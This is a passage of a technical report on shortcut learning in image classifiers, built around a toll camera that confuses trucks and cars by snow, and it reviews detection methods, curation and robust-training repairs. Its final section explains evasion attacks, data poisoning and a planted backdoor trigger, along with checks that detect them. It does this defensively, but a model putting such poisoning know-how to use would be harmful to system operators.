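The result is often speckled, so SmoothGrad averages it over many copies of the picture with random noise added. Region-removal methods cover different parts of the picture and record how much the score falls, as in the test with the sliding black square on radar pictures. LIME fits a simple model to the results, and SHAP uses Shapley values to divide credit for the score among the parts.

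Adebayo and colleagues tested whether such explanations reveal a shortcut nobody suspects. In training sets of hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs, they tied one class to an artificial cue (a hospital tag, stripes or a slightly blurred background). They kept the networks with a spurious score above 85% and compared them with sound networks that scored below 10% for every cue. They measured the similarity between two heat maps on a scale where 0.2 to 0.4 is weak and above 0.75 is strong.

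When the researchers knew about the tag and chose pictures that contained it, the heat maps usually marked it. On hand X-rays, their similarity to a map that marked only the tag was between 0.65 and 0.81. But the maps also marked the tag for networks that did not rely on it. On the dog pictures, the simplest gradient method scored 0.71 for the network that relied on the tag and 0.76 for the one that did not. No method reliably revealed the blur.

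The researchers also looked at maps of pictures without the tag, as a developer unaware of it might, and concluded that these maps would not alert anyone. That is partly a matter of interpretation, because the two networks' maps did differ, with a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39 on hand X-rays for three of the four methods. But a developer normally has no sound network for comparison, and a map of a picture without the tag cannot highlight the tag.

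They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate dog-breed classifiers from 1 (definitely do not recommend) to 5 (definitely recommend). Only some participants were warned about possible spurious cues. Without a warning, the median rating for a classifier with a shortcut was 4 among people who saw only its answers and 3 among people who also saw any of three kinds of explanation. The explanations lowered confidence a little, but not enough for people to reject the classifier. With a warning, the median fell to 2 for only one kind of explanation, which measures how strongly the answer depends on a concept the user has defined in advance, such as stripes.

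Explanations did help most students identify the snow as a cue in the wolf and husky experiment, where it was large and visible. The results are compatible if explanations mainly help people notice or confirm a cue they can see. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some explanation methods may detect unknown shortcuts, and it proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on that task.

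Clark and colleagues' watermark experiment provides newer evidence about false alarms. They applied five heat-map methods to their three kinds of network and measured how much importance fell on the watermarked area compared with the average for the whole picture. The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained more than 45% of the variation in this measure, while whether the watermark had been linked to the label in training explained at most 3%. Even networks trained without watermarks produced maps that highlighted them, and the maps looked much like the output of a simple edge-finding filter.

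In a famous earlier finding, a heat map appeared to show that a horse classifier relied on a photographer's watermark. This may therefore be weaker evidence than it seemed, because the map might have highlighted the watermark even if the classifier did not rely on it. Clark and colleagues used the same method with the same settings. However, their main experiment used a sharp-edged mark, and none of the five methods works by covering parts of an image and recording the effect. Heat maps might highlight a smooth field of snow less than a watermark, in which case the greater danger would be failing to detect a classifier's reliance on the snow.

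### Looking for the cause in the training pictures

When a classifier calls a truck on dry road a car, the absence of snow may be part of the reason. A heat map of that picture cannot mark snow that is not there. Bacha and George's method, training feature attribution, instead looks for the parts of the training pictures that led to the answer.

It starts by calculating the gradient of the loss for the misclassified test picture and for each training picture. Each gradient is a long list of numbers that can be treated as a direction. The method compares the two directions by the cosine of the angle between them:

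*S* = cos(gradient for the test picture, gradient for the training picture)

A small training step that reduces the loss on the training picture would also reduce the loss on the test picture if *S* is positive, but increase it if *S* is negative. The method ranks the training pictures by *S* and then calculates how *S* changes with each pixel of a highly ranked one. This produces a heat map of the training picture that depends on the test picture. For a training photograph of a person with a dog, the map highlights the person when the test picture shows a person and the dog when it shows a dog.

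To test the method, Bacha and George trained a network to tell sheep from cows and added a red square to the bottom right corner of the training pictures of sheep. The test pictures had no squares, and the network often mistook the sheep for cows. For one such mistake, Grad-CAM mainly highlighted the sheep, which would have suggested that the network was using the right part of the picture. The new method identified training pictures of sheep with the red square as the most influential, and its heat map highlighted the square.

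They also checked whether the highlighted pixels matter. Using small photographs, they kept only the top 20% of a training picture's pixels, replaced the rest with an average color and took one more training step. The loss on the test picture fell by 0.08. When they kept a random 20% instead, it rose by 0.08. The advantage over random pixels shrank as they kept more of the picture, and it was no longer statistically significant when they kept 70%.

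In a last experiment, they put a colored patch on a share of the training pictures of dogs, ranging from none to all. As the share grew, the network more often misclassified ships with the patch as dogs, and more of the heat maps' strongest pixels fell inside the patch. This fits their explanation, but some of the increase in highlighted pixels would occur anyway, because a heat map can only highlight a patch in a training picture that has one. The patch is also the kind of sharp-edged object that Clark and colleagues found heat maps highlighting for the wrong reason. A stricter test would put the patch on every class equally and check that the method no longer highlights it. There is also no evidence yet that the method can pick out something as diffuse as snow.

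The method still works only when there is a mistake to explain. A developer whose random test contains five trucks on dry road has at most five chances to find a mistake that reveals the selection error.

### Searching for shortcuts automatically

Researchers have also tried to automate the search for suspect cues. An older method, Spectral Relevance Analysis, groups the heat maps of many pictures by similarity so that a person can look for an odd group, such as pictures of wolves that the classifier recognized by the ground. Developers most need the method when features are complex or the exceptions are very rare, but Delzer and Bender found that it struggles in those cases.

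Newer methods use language models to describe a suspected shortcut in words. The clearest evaluation used audio classifiers. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, mask short segments of a recording to find those that most affect the classifier's output, then silence all but the top 10%. Six audio-language models describe what remains. A text model then condenses the descriptions of 30 recordings per class into five recurring concepts, and the system keeps a concept if at least three of the six audio models support it.

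The researchers trained classifiers on recordings in which a target sound always occurred with another sound, such as applause with laughter. They judged that a classifier had learned a shortcut if its recall, their measure of accuracy, fell significantly without the second sound.

| Target and accompanying sound | Recall with it | Recall without it | Concept that named it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause and laughter | 0.94 | 0.87 | Laughter |
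| Car and male speech | 0.90 | 0.77 | Male speech |
| Liquid and female speech | 0.85 | 0.58 | Speaking |
| Bird and wind | 0.89 | 0.71 | Continuous sound |
| Dog and clock | 0.79 | 0.80 | None |

The classifiers had learned four of the five shortcuts, and the system named three of them clearly. It described the fourth only as "continuous sound", so a person would have to listen to the recordings to recognize wind. The system did not report a clock for the dog classifier, which had not learned that shortcut.

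Bolaños and colleagues report no false alarms, but this depends on what counts as one. For an applause classifier trained without laughter, the system also listed "beep", "crowd noise" and "explosion". The researchers attribute the crowd noise to real background sounds, the beep to music cut off abruptly, and the explosion to a misidentified burst of applause. They could judge this because they had built the data sets. A developer who does not know the answer would have to investigate each item. Five pairs of sounds are also too few to estimate how often the method misses something.

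Chen and colleagues look for spurious concepts inside vision transformers, networks that process a picture as a grid of patches. They break the network's internal activity down into concepts, then measure how strongly each concept is connected to a class and how often it appears in pictures of that class. They flag a concept as spurious if the connection is strong but the concept is rare. In a network trained on ImageNet, this method flagged graffiti for freight cars and bird feeders for hummingbirds, which agrees with earlier work. However, they show results for only these two classes, and a person still has to work out what each concept means.

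The method also depends on the pictures it uses to determine what is rare. Chen and colleagues combine three large collections for this reason. If the toll operator used the contractor's pictures instead, snow would be strongly associated with trucks and appear in 95% of the truck pictures, so the method would classify it as a legitimate feature.

Other tools look for other kinds of cue. *SPELUNKA* (2026) searches vision-language models for unexpected associations using picture captions and a language model, so it probably finds only things that a caption would mention. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) targets cues that people cannot see, such as traces of a patient's sex in a chest X-ray, and compares heat maps statistically instead of by eye. Kang (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, removes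 one patch at a time and checks whether the patches that matter lie on the object. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) adds up heat maps over named regions of many pictures, and it reports finding reliance on shortcuts that hardly affected accuracy. That would help an operator discover that a classifier relies on snow before the snow melts and its accuracy drops.

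A suspected problem found in any of these ways still needs to be measured. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) used heat maps to show that two networks responded to people in photographs of fish. Some kinds of fish appear with a person more often than others, for instance in someone's hands. The researchers gathered all the fish pictures that contained a person and weighted the classes so that the person's presence no longer indicated the kind of fish. On these pictures, one network's accuracy dropped below 80% and the other's was 75.6%.

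## How does dataset curation prevent the error?

The toll contractor made the mistake before anyone trained a network, by photographing trucks and cars in different places and seasons. Dataset curation, which means planning, collecting, selecting, checking and documenting the examples, can prevent the error at that stage. If snow is as common behind cars as behind trucks, it doesn't help a classifier tell them apart.

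In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested this by building versions of Waterbirds that differed in how often the background matched the bird and training the same kind of network on each.

| Training birds on a matching background | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% |
| 95% | 73.8% |
| 100% | 38.4% |

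A network trained on birds against plain gray scored 95.5% on its worst group when the test birds were also on gray, but 75.2% when they had real backgrounds. Erasing the background from the training pictures is therefore a poor substitute for balancing it, probably because the network never learns to ignore trees and waves.

### A collection plan for the toll camera

The operator should first list the plazas, months, hours and vehicles for which the camera will be used. This list determines what the pictures must cover. If sand blows across the road at a coastal plaza, the plan should include sand, even though it has nothing to do with the contractor's snow.

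The operator next lists conditions that could correlate with vehicle type, such as weather, season, site, camera, time of day and photographer. For each condition, the operator counts trucks and cars separately and sets a minimum for every cell of the resulting table. In the test set, 300 different vehicles per cell is a reasonable minimum, since a perfect score on 300 puts the error rate below about 1%. Training sets have no comparable rule, because the number needed depends on how hard the vehicles are to recognize.

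Covering every combination of conditions soon becomes impractical. Six conditions with two values each give 64 combinations, or 128 cells with two vehicle types, and 300 pictures per cell would take 38,400 pictures. If each condition is crossed only with vehicle type, each picture counts toward six cells, so 1,200 well-chosen pictures could meet all the minimums. But a combination of conditions could still predict the label. If the contractor photographed trucks in snow by day and on dry road at night, and cars in snow at night and on dry road by day, neither snow nor darkness alone would predict the label, but the two together would predict it perfectly.

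The most useful rule is to collect both classes under the same conditions. At each session, the photographer photographs the next truck and then the next car to pass. Anything that stays the same during the session is then equally common in pictures of both, including things nobody thought to list, such as a smear on the lens. Statisticians call this blocking. It does not remove differences between trucks and cars within a session. If trucks keep to the right-hand lane, the lane still predicts the label. Blocking also does not ensure that the dataset covers a wide range of conditions, since 1,000 matched pictures from one dry afternoon contain no snow.

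For every picture, the contractor should record the date, time, site, camera, lane and photographer, and which frames show the same vehicle. Without this record, nobody can later count the cells or separate the sites. The operator should reserve some plazas for testing before training starts, and photograph both vehicle types there in all the listed conditions.

### Three repairs for the 1,000 pictures

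An operator who already has the contractor's pictures can balance the four groups by discarding, collecting or weighting.

| Repair | Different pictures | Different pictures of trucks on dry road | Size of an equally informative balanced set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut every group to 25 | 100 | 25 | 100 |
| Collect 450 more trucks on dry road and 450 more cars in snow | 1,900 | 475 | 1,900 |
| Count each of the 50 exceptions 19 times | 1,000 | 25 | 190 |

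All three make snow equally common behind trucks and cars. The last column compares how precisely each set estimates a classifier's average loss when the four groups count equally. If the loss varies by the same amount *σ*² within every group, and the groups contain *n*₁ to *n*₄ different pictures, the variance of the estimate is

(*σ*²/16) × (1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂ + 1/*n*₃ + 1/*n*₄)

For the weighted set this is (*σ*²/16) × (2/475 + 2/25) = *σ*²/190, the same as for 190 pictures divided equally among the groups. By this measure, keeping the other 900 pictures instead of discarding them helps only as much as adding 90 equally divided pictures, because the set still has only 25 trucks on dry road.

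Cutting the larger groups down to the size of the smallest costs nothing and works well when the smallest group is large. The balanced CelebA subset that gave good results earlier still held about 5,500 pictures, because the smallest group had 1,387, according to Sagawa and colleagues. The toll operator would be left with 100 pictures, which is too few to teach a network much about vehicles.

Giving the 50 exceptions more weight keeps all the pictures in the training set, but a large network can memorize those 50. Once their loss is close to zero, multiplying it by 19 makes little difference. On the Waterbirds dataset, Sagawa and colleagues gave the rare groups extra weight and also limited memorization, and accuracy on the worst group rose from 63.7% to 88.0%.

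Collecting 900 more pictures is the best repair and the most expensive, and it can still go wrong. Suppose all the original pictures in snow came from the depot and all those on dry road came from the town. The contractor could most easily get trucks on dry road by returning to the depot in July, and cars in snow by returning to the town in January. The groups would then be equal in size, but 925 of the 950 trucks would be at the depot and 925 of the 950 cars in the town. A network could classify the pictures by place alone and be right 97% of the time. The contractor should instead photograph trucks in the town and cars at the depot, which balances place, season and snow.

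### How Waterbirds tests a repair

Researchers compare repairs on Waterbirds more than on any vehicle dataset, so the way it was built affects what they know about those repairs. Sagawa and colleagues took the birds from a collection with an exact outline for every bird. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all others count as landbirds. The water backgrounds are oceans and lakes, and the land backgrounds are bamboo and broadleaf forests.

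| | On land | On water |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

Unlike the training set, the validation and test sets show half of each kind of bird on land and half on water. Balancing the test set is good practice, but balancing the validation set gives researchers the unrealistic advantage that Delzer and Bender warned about.

### Robust training with known groups

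Sometimes nobody can collect the missing pictures. The depot may have closed, or the camera may no longer exist. If the provenance record still shows which background each picture has, the developer can change the quantity that training reduces. Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, replaces the average loss over all pictures with the average loss of the worst group:

*R*<sub>worst</sub>(*w*) = max over groups *g* of (1/*n*<sub>g</sub>) × [sum of loss(*w*; *x*, *y*) over the pictures in group *g*]

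The procedure gives each group a weight. After each step, it raises each group's weight in proportion to the exponential of that group's loss, then rescales the weights to add up to one. Groups with larger weights change the network more.

In the two-cue calculation for the toll camera, the classifier that combined snow and shape had the lowest average loss, 0.119, but its loss on trucks on dry road was about 1.54. The classifier that used shape alone had a loss of 0.325 in every group. Standard training therefore selects the combined classifier, which has the lower average loss, while group DRO selects the shape-only classifier, which has the lower worst-group loss.

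Group DRO can fail when a large network fits every training picture, because the worst group's training loss is then also near zero. Sagawa and colleagues found this on CelebA, where group DRO and standard training both had 41.1% accuracy on the worst group. They had to prevent the perfect fit by penalizing large weights or stopping training early.

| Waterbirds | Standard training, worst group | Group DRO, worst group |
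|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% |

The same restraint made standard training less accurate on the rare groups, because the model could no longer memorize them. After a wider search over settings, group DRO reached 91.4%, compared with 88.0% for simple weighting and 63.7% for standard training. Average accuracy fell from 97.0% to 93.5%, so the method is somewhat less accurate on pictures like the training data.

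The groups need not be exactly right. In a further experiment on CelebA, where a person's sex is the misleading cue for hair color, the researchers defined the groups by "wearing lipstick" and four irrelevant attributes instead of by sex. Group DRO still reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original groups, compared with 86.7% when sex defined the groups and 37.8% with standard training. A toll operator who had recorded the month but not whether there was snow could therefore expect some of the benefit.

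### Finding the exceptions by their errors

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, avoid labeling the background of every training picture. They train a standard network for a short time and collect the training pictures it gets wrong in an error set *E*. Then they train a second network with a larger weight *λ* on those pictures:

loss = *λ* × (sum of losses in *E*) + (sum of losses outside *E*)

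If the first toll classifier followed the snow rule, its errors would be exactly the 50 exceptions. Weighting those errors by *λ* = 19 would reproduce the weighting repair without anyone having to record which images contain snow. The first training run has to be short, because a network that memorizes the exceptions leaves no errors to weight.

The separation was less precise on Waterbirds. The error set included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but they made up only 19.1% of the set. This was still enough to raise worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 86.7%, while average accuracy fell from 97.3% to 93.3%.

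The developer still needs a validation set with labeled backgrounds to choose *λ* and the length of the first training. When Liu and colleagues chose these settings by average accuracy instead, accuracy on the worst group was 62.5%. The labeled set can be small: with 119 validation pictures, worst-group accuracy was 86.9%, though with half as many it dropped to 76.0%. The method therefore saves most of the labeling, but someone must already suspect that the classifier relies on a background such as snow.

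### Retraining the last layer

A network's last layer adds up the features that earlier layers detect, with a weight for each. Kirichenko and colleagues suspected that networks trained on skewed pictures detect the right features but weight them badly. They took networks trained on the usual version of Waterbirds, in which 95% of birds appear on their matching background, and tested them on birds against plain gray. Accuracy on the worst group was 93.7%, close to the 94.7% of a network trained on balanced backgrounds. Even the network that had never seen a bird on the wrong background scored 94%.

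Deep feature reweighting repairs a trained classifier by freezing the earlier layers and refitting only the last one on a small set with groups of equal size. In the two-cue toll model, this would leave the weight of shape at 2.20 and reduce the weight of snow to zero. The 100-picture set can be used for this, because refitting one layer takes far fewer pictures than training a whole network.

The operator faces a trade-off, though. Kirichenko and colleagues found that refitting works much better on pictures that the network did not see in its first training. But if the operator reserves all 50 exceptions for the last layer, the first training set has none, and the network may fail to learn the shape. In tests with a simple digit above a harder picture, the researchers could recover the harder feature when the digit matched the label 95% or 99% of the time. When the digit always matched the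 label, they could still recover the harder feature if the lower picture showed another digit or a piece of clothing, but not reliably if it showed a car or truck.

LaBonte and Muthukumar note that both methods for avoiding full labeling rely on assumptions that still lack a theoretical justification. Just Train Twice assumes that networks learn the misleading feature faster than the core feature, and last-layer retraining assumes that they learn both.

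### Putting the vehicle on another background

Weighting and retraining need at least a few pictures of trucks on dry road. When there are none, the developer has to make them. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) describes an inexpensive way to do this. A person marks which squares of a 16-by-16 grid contain the object in a few hundred pictures, and a small network learns to do the same for the rest of the pictures. A second program fills the hole left by the object. During training, the computer pastes each object onto a random background, drawing equally often from the backgrounds of each class.

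For Waterbirds, one person marked the birds in 287 pictures in a little over four hours. Filling the gap left by each bird with plausible generated scenery instead of an average color raised accuracy on the worst group by only about two points. Including some background in the marked area did little damage, but leaving out part of the bird lowered accuracy sharply, presumably because the "empty" backgrounds still contained parts of birds.

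Generated backgrounds are an alternative to cutting and pasting. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) takes each picture's background label from the prompt that produced the background, so nobody has to label the groups for group DRO by hand.

Roder and Schweighofer compared several repairs on Waterbirds, with and without the 240 exceptions in the training set. The table shows worst-group accuracy. The swapping scores are calculated from the margins Roder and Schweighofer report.

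| Method | Extra information it needs | With exceptions | Without exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | None | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Group DRO | Background of every picture | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| Last-layer retraining | A small set with equal groups | 90.7% | 15.1% |
| Background swapping | Rough outlines of 287 birds | About 93% | 92.2% |

Group DRO scored lower here than its original 91.4%. One likely reason is that Roder and Schweighofer used average accuracy to decide when to stop training, whereas the method's developers used accuracy on the worst group. Last-layer retraining collapsed when the training data had no exceptions, because there was nothing to build a balanced set from, even though the network may well have learned to recognize the birds. Another common remedy, distorting colors and blending training pictures together, lowered the score on data without exceptions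 from 33.4% to 15.9%.

Results on Waterbirds, however, overstate how well background swapping works, because the test pictures are also birds pasted onto backgrounds, the same kind of picture that the method uses for training. Results were more mixed on Spawrious, a set of computer-generated pictures of dogs in complete scenes. Across its six versions, worst-group accuracy with swapping ranged from 64.3% to 92.6%.

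The researchers also made a vehicle set that resembles the toll problem, with 4,096 generated pictures of sedans, minivans, SUVs and pickup trucks in urban, highway, rural and off-road settings. Each type appears in only two of the settings in training, and the test exchanges the settings between types. On the worst group, standard training scored 9.5%, group DRO 4.8% and last-layer retraining 9.2%. Swapping scored 87.2%, or 90.1% with exact outlines. These pictures are also not composites, which partly addresses the objection. But the vehicles are artificial and consistently framed, and vehicles in real roadside pictures are probably harder to cut out.

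Swapping backgrounds cannot remove a cue attached to the vehicle. A truck photographed at the depot still has snow on its roof and winter light on its side when its image is pasted onto a dry road. Roder and Schweighofer themselves warn against treating the method as a substitute for careful curation.

### How far the 2025 and 2026 results can be trusted

Much of the success on Waterbirds depends on a pretrained network and a validation set with labeled backgrounds, which a toll operator may not have. In 2025, Li and colleagues trained every network from scratch and chose the settings without using the backgrounds. Just Train Twice then scored 32.9% on the worst group, and last-layer retraining balanced only by class scored 31.6%, compared with 32.2% for standard training. Since they changed both things at once, their result does not show which mattered more. But a developer who has neither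 a pretrained network nor a labeled validation set should not expect 87% or 91%.

A better starting network may reduce the need for exceptions in the training data. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) starts from vision-language models such as CLIP and adds a training stage that makes them less sensitive to backgrounds. Accuracy on the worst group stayed above 90% even when every training bird matched its background. Prompting a large model to ignore the background was less effective. In Roder and Schweighofer's tests, the vision-language model Qwen3-VL scored 70.6% on the worst group with that instruction and considerably less without it.

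### When choosing a subset makes the skew worse

Curation also includes discarding pictures. An operator with a million frames from its plazas may want to train on a small share of them to save computing time, and researchers have developed scores to choose the most useful ones. To compute one common score, they train a network briefly and measure the distance between its predicted probabilities and the correct answer. With two classes, this distance is √2 × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability the network assigns to the correct label. Harder pictures have higher scores.

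In the toll set, a network that predicts the label from snow with 95% confidence has a score of 0.07 on each of the 950 ordinary pictures and 1.34 on each of the 50 exceptions. A developer who keeps the 400 easiest pictures, those with the lowest scores, loses every exception, and snow then predicts the label perfectly. Keeping the 400 hardest, those with the highest scores, retains all 50 exceptions and raises their share from 5% to 12.5%.

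Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, tested five such scores on ten data sets. They measured the skew of each subset by its bias level, the largest value of

*P* / *P*

over all pairs of label and background. This is the ratio that came to 1.9 for snow and trucks in the contractor's set, and it would be 1 with no skew. The table shows worst-group accuracy after training on 40% of the pictures, chosen with the score described above or by two simpler methods.

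| Data set and misleading cue | Random | Equal groups | Hardest | Easiest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 58.2% | 83.3% | 74.6% | 30.2% |
| UrbanCars | 44.8% | 64.0% | 52.0% | 15.6% |
| UrbanCars (second object) | 52.0% | 61.6% | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| UrbanCars (both) | 16.8% | 50.4% | 23.2% | 7.2% |
| CelebA (sex, when predicting hair color) | 58.9% | 71.1% | 38.3% | 79.0% |

In the first four rows, choosing easy pictures gave worse results for the worst-performing group than choosing at random. This mistake is easy to miss because, with very small subsets, easy pictures often give better average accuracy than hard ones. Scores based on a picture's distance from similar pictures, as measured by a network already trained on other data, were less risky. On most of the realistic sets, these scores barely distinguished exceptions from ordinary pictures, so they left the skew roughly unchanged.

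The pattern reverses on CelebA, which shows that hard pictures are not always rare combinations. Some may be blurred or mislabeled. This matters most in small subsets. On Waterbirds and UrbanCars, choosing the hardest pictures helped only when the subset exceeded about 10% of the data, and on two other datasets the threshold was about 40%.

Equal groups alone do not guarantee a good result. When Dharmasiri and colleagues fixed the number of pictures from each group and chose the hardest within it, worst-group accuracy was generally lower than with a random choice. *Mind the Tail* (2026) reports the same effect on Waterbirds. Random selection scored 52.3%, and 63.7% with a better mix of groups. With that mix, choosing the easiest pictures scored 64.0%, but choosing the hardest scored 52.2%, which erased the gain from the better mix.

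An experiment with Just Train Twice seems to contradict this. Liu and colleagues replaced every picture in the error set with a random one from the same group, and accuracy fell by only 0.7 points. But they kept the whole training set and changed only the weights, whereas a network trained on a small subset of hard pictures has few clear examples to learn from. The toll operator would therefore do best to set the number of pictures for each group first, then choose at random within each group.

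### Does curation prevent the error?

The evidence that dataset curation prevents the error is strong for conditions that someone recorded and balanced, and weaker for all others. Balancing the backgrounds in the Waterbirds dataset raised worst-group accuracy by 18 points, and balancing pneumonia rates between two hospitals improved the classifier's results at a third hospital.

Unknown conditions are the most serious limit, because every repair that relies on groups requires someone to have identified those groups. Photographing trucks and cars in the same sessions protects against many unidentified conditions, but not against those that differ between trucks and cars within a session, such as lane, speed or distance from the camera. Training a network on the backgrounds alone, as described earlier, can reveal some of these conditions before the operator installs anything.

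Several misleading cues are harder to correct than one. In the UrbanCars results, training on a subset with equal groups brought accuracy on the worst group to 64.0% when only the background was misleading and 61.6% when only the second object was, but to 50.4% when both were. This was partly because some combinations were too rare to fill their share of the subset. Each new two-valued condition doubles the number of combinations, so with two classes and ten conditions, 300 pictures per combination would require 614,400 pictures.

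Some cells are also expensive or impossible to fill. After months of work, the ATRNet-STAR team still left most of its vehicle types out of the woodland scene. Nobody can photograph ordinary cars in snow on a mine road closed to cars. An operator in this position can swap the backgrounds in the training pictures, keep a person in charge of the cases those pictures do not cover, or not use the camera there.

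The operator can reduce the cost by spending on pictures of the most underrepresented groups. The contractor's set already has enough pictures of trucks in snow, but 100 new pictures of trucks on dry road would increase that group fivefold. Another 100 pictures collected the old way would add only two or three trucks on dry road.

### What documentation adds

A datasheet is a document that accompanies a data set and records its creators' answers to a fixed list of questions: who collected the pictures and why, where, when and with what equipment, how they chose and labeled them, and which uses they consider unsuitable. It doesn't change the pictures, but it lets a buyer who never met the contractor find the skew before training starts.

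An operator should require the datasheet to count every recorded condition separately for each class. The contractor could truthfully report 500 trucks and 500 cars, and 500 pictures in snow and 500 on dry road, even if every truck was photographed in snow and every car on dry road. Both totals would look balanced, and the problem would appear only if the datasheet counted snow separately for trucks and cars.

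Good records also let later users check one another's work. Roder and Schweighofer found, however, that the published description of Spawrious and its official program assign some groups to different difficulty levels. They had to choose one version, and anyone who chose the other would get results for a different test under the same name.

Data-quality standards can turn such questions into requirements that an outsider can audit, and some laws now impose duties of this kind. Whether they help here depends on the criteria. The contractor's pictures would pass a check for correct labels, missing entries, duplicates and equal class sizes, but they would fail a requirement that each class represent the conditions of use, if the operator had written those conditions down. A purchase contract could include that requirement in one line, with a minimum number of pictures of trucks and of cars for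 each plaza, season and type of weather, and payment due only when every minimum is met.

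## How does a learned shortcut become a security weakness?

A contract with minimum counts protects the toll operator against a careless contractor, but much less against someone who wants the camera to fail. That person could exploit a shortcut the network learned by accident, or plant one by tampering with the training data. A security classifier built to detect attacks may also have learned a quirk of its data set instead of hostile behavior, which leaves its owner exposed even if no attacker has studied the classifier.

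### Exploiting an accidental shortcut

Under the snow rule, every truck on a dry road pays the car toll. A haulage company that compared its bills could work this out and schedule its trucks for dry days, without accessing the operator's computers. This would be a simple form of evasion attack. *Machine learning principles*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, defines an evasion attack as giving a system an input designed to make it fail.

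A classifier's average accuracy on ordinary traffic doesn't apply to a company trying to cheat the toll, which can put all its trucks in the group where the classifier does worst. The earlier classifier with graded evidence was right 55% of the time on that group, so the company would pay the car toll on 45% of its trips. Attackers may also be able to change the background themselves. Researchers found a misleading background for most of the ImageNet objects they tested, but they pasted it in by computer, which is easier than changing the scenery behind a real truck.

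An attacker has to find the shortcut before exploiting it deliberately. NCSC warns that publishing too much about a model's performance, design and training data can help an adversary. Good documentation can therefore help attackers as well as buyers. If a datasheet includes a warning about snow behind 95% of the trucks, a haulage company can use it to choose when to drive. NCSC asks developers to weigh the benefits of sharing against the risks. The toll operator could show the datasheet to buyers and auditors without publishing it, but secrecy would not help for long, because the haulage company can learn the same thing from its own toll bills.

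### Planting a shortcut

The NCSC defines data poisoning as introducing malicious data into training to degrade a model's overall performance, make it fail on a specific input, or create a backdoor for later use. A backdoor is a shortcut tied to a trigger, a cue that the attacker controls.

Suppose someone tampers with a balanced set of 1,000 toll pictures so that ten of the 500 labeled "car" show trucks with a small blue disc on the door. In training, the disc works much like snow, because both predict the label in the training data and relying on either lowers the loss. The colored patch that Bacha and George added to training pictures of dogs worked in a similar way. Whether ten pictures would be enough to teach the toll camera's network this shortcut depends on the network and how easily it can detect the disc.

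The disc differs from snow in intent and in rarity. One can measure the second difference with mutual information, the amount by which knowing a cue reduces uncertainty about the label:

*I* = sum over all cue values *x* and labels *y* of *P*(*x*, *y*) × log₂[*P*(*x*, *y*) / (*P*(*x*) × *P*(*y*))]

With equal numbers of trucks and cars, a cue that always identifies the label scores 1 bit. Snow in the contractor's set scores 0.71 bits. The disc predicts "car" perfectly whenever it appears, but it appears so seldom that it scores only 0.01 bits. A search for cues strongly associated with the label would rank snow first and could easily miss the disc.

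| Check | Snow behind 95% of trucks | Disc on ten mislabeled trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Random held-out test | Misses it | Misses it |
| Accuracy by vehicle type and weather | Finds it | Misses it |
| New network trained on backgrounds alone | Finds it | Misses it |
| Rechecking labels | Misses it | Finds it if the sample includes one of the ten |
| Comparing files with signed originals | Misses it | Finds it if the tampering came after signing |
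| Trial at the toll plaza | Finds it if the weather varies | Misses it unless a truck with a disc passes |

A backdoor can even raise a network's score on the held-out test. If the operator draws 200 test pictures at random after the tampering, about two will show the disc with the label "car", and the test will count a compromised network's answer of "car" as correct. Rechecking 100 random labels gives about a 65% chance of finding at least one of the ten mislabeled trucks. But this check finds nothing if the attacker ties the trigger to a label using only correctly labeled pictures, as Bacha and George did with dogs.

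The operator's own photographs are vulnerable mainly to insiders and to people who break into its storage. Large collections gathered from the web are more exposed. *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, describes two ways to tamper with them. Some data sets are lists of web addresses, so whoever buys an expired address can change the picture it leads to. According to the guidance, controlling enough of a data set to poison it effectively costs roughly $1,000 in many cases and as little as $60 in some. Other collections copy a site such as Wikipedia at known times, so someone can insert false material just before the copy. The guidance cites an industry analysis in which attackers could have poisoned up to 6.5% of Wikipedia. These figures describe possible attacks, not recorded ones.

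### Detectors that learned where their data came from

The tank story reached security professionals through NCC Group's guide to attacks on learning systems, but security research has better-documented examples. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) looked for ten common flaws in 30 papers published at four leading security conferences over the previous decade. The papers covered malware, network intrusion, software vulnerabilities and several other topics. Two reviewers read each paper, and a third helped settle disputes.

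Sampling bias was at least partly present in 27 of the 30 papers (90%), and spurious correlations were clearly present in six (20%). Sampling bias means that the data do not represent the real problem well, which can happen without tying any feature to the label, so the 90% figure is not the share of papers with a shortcut. The 20% figure is probably too low for these papers, because the reviewers gave authors the benefit of the doubt and often could not tell whether a model relied on a shortcut when a paper did not try to explain the model's decisions. Neither figure is a precise estimate for the whole field, because the researchers picked papers they considered representative instead of drawing them at random.

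*Chasing Shadows* (2025) repeats the earlier review for security research on large language models and labels spurious correlations "likely present" in more than 20% of papers. That label means the reviewers suspected the flaw without explicit evidence, so the figure does not show whether the problem has become more common since the earlier review.

Arp and colleagues also measured how such flaws affect results, and their Android example closely resembles the contractor's photographs. About 80% of the apps drawn from AndroZoo, a collection of more than 11 million, come from Google Play. But among apps that at least ten virus scanners flag, about 70% come from Chinese stores. A data set built without accounting for this difference will have mostly harmless apps from one source and mostly malicious apps from another.

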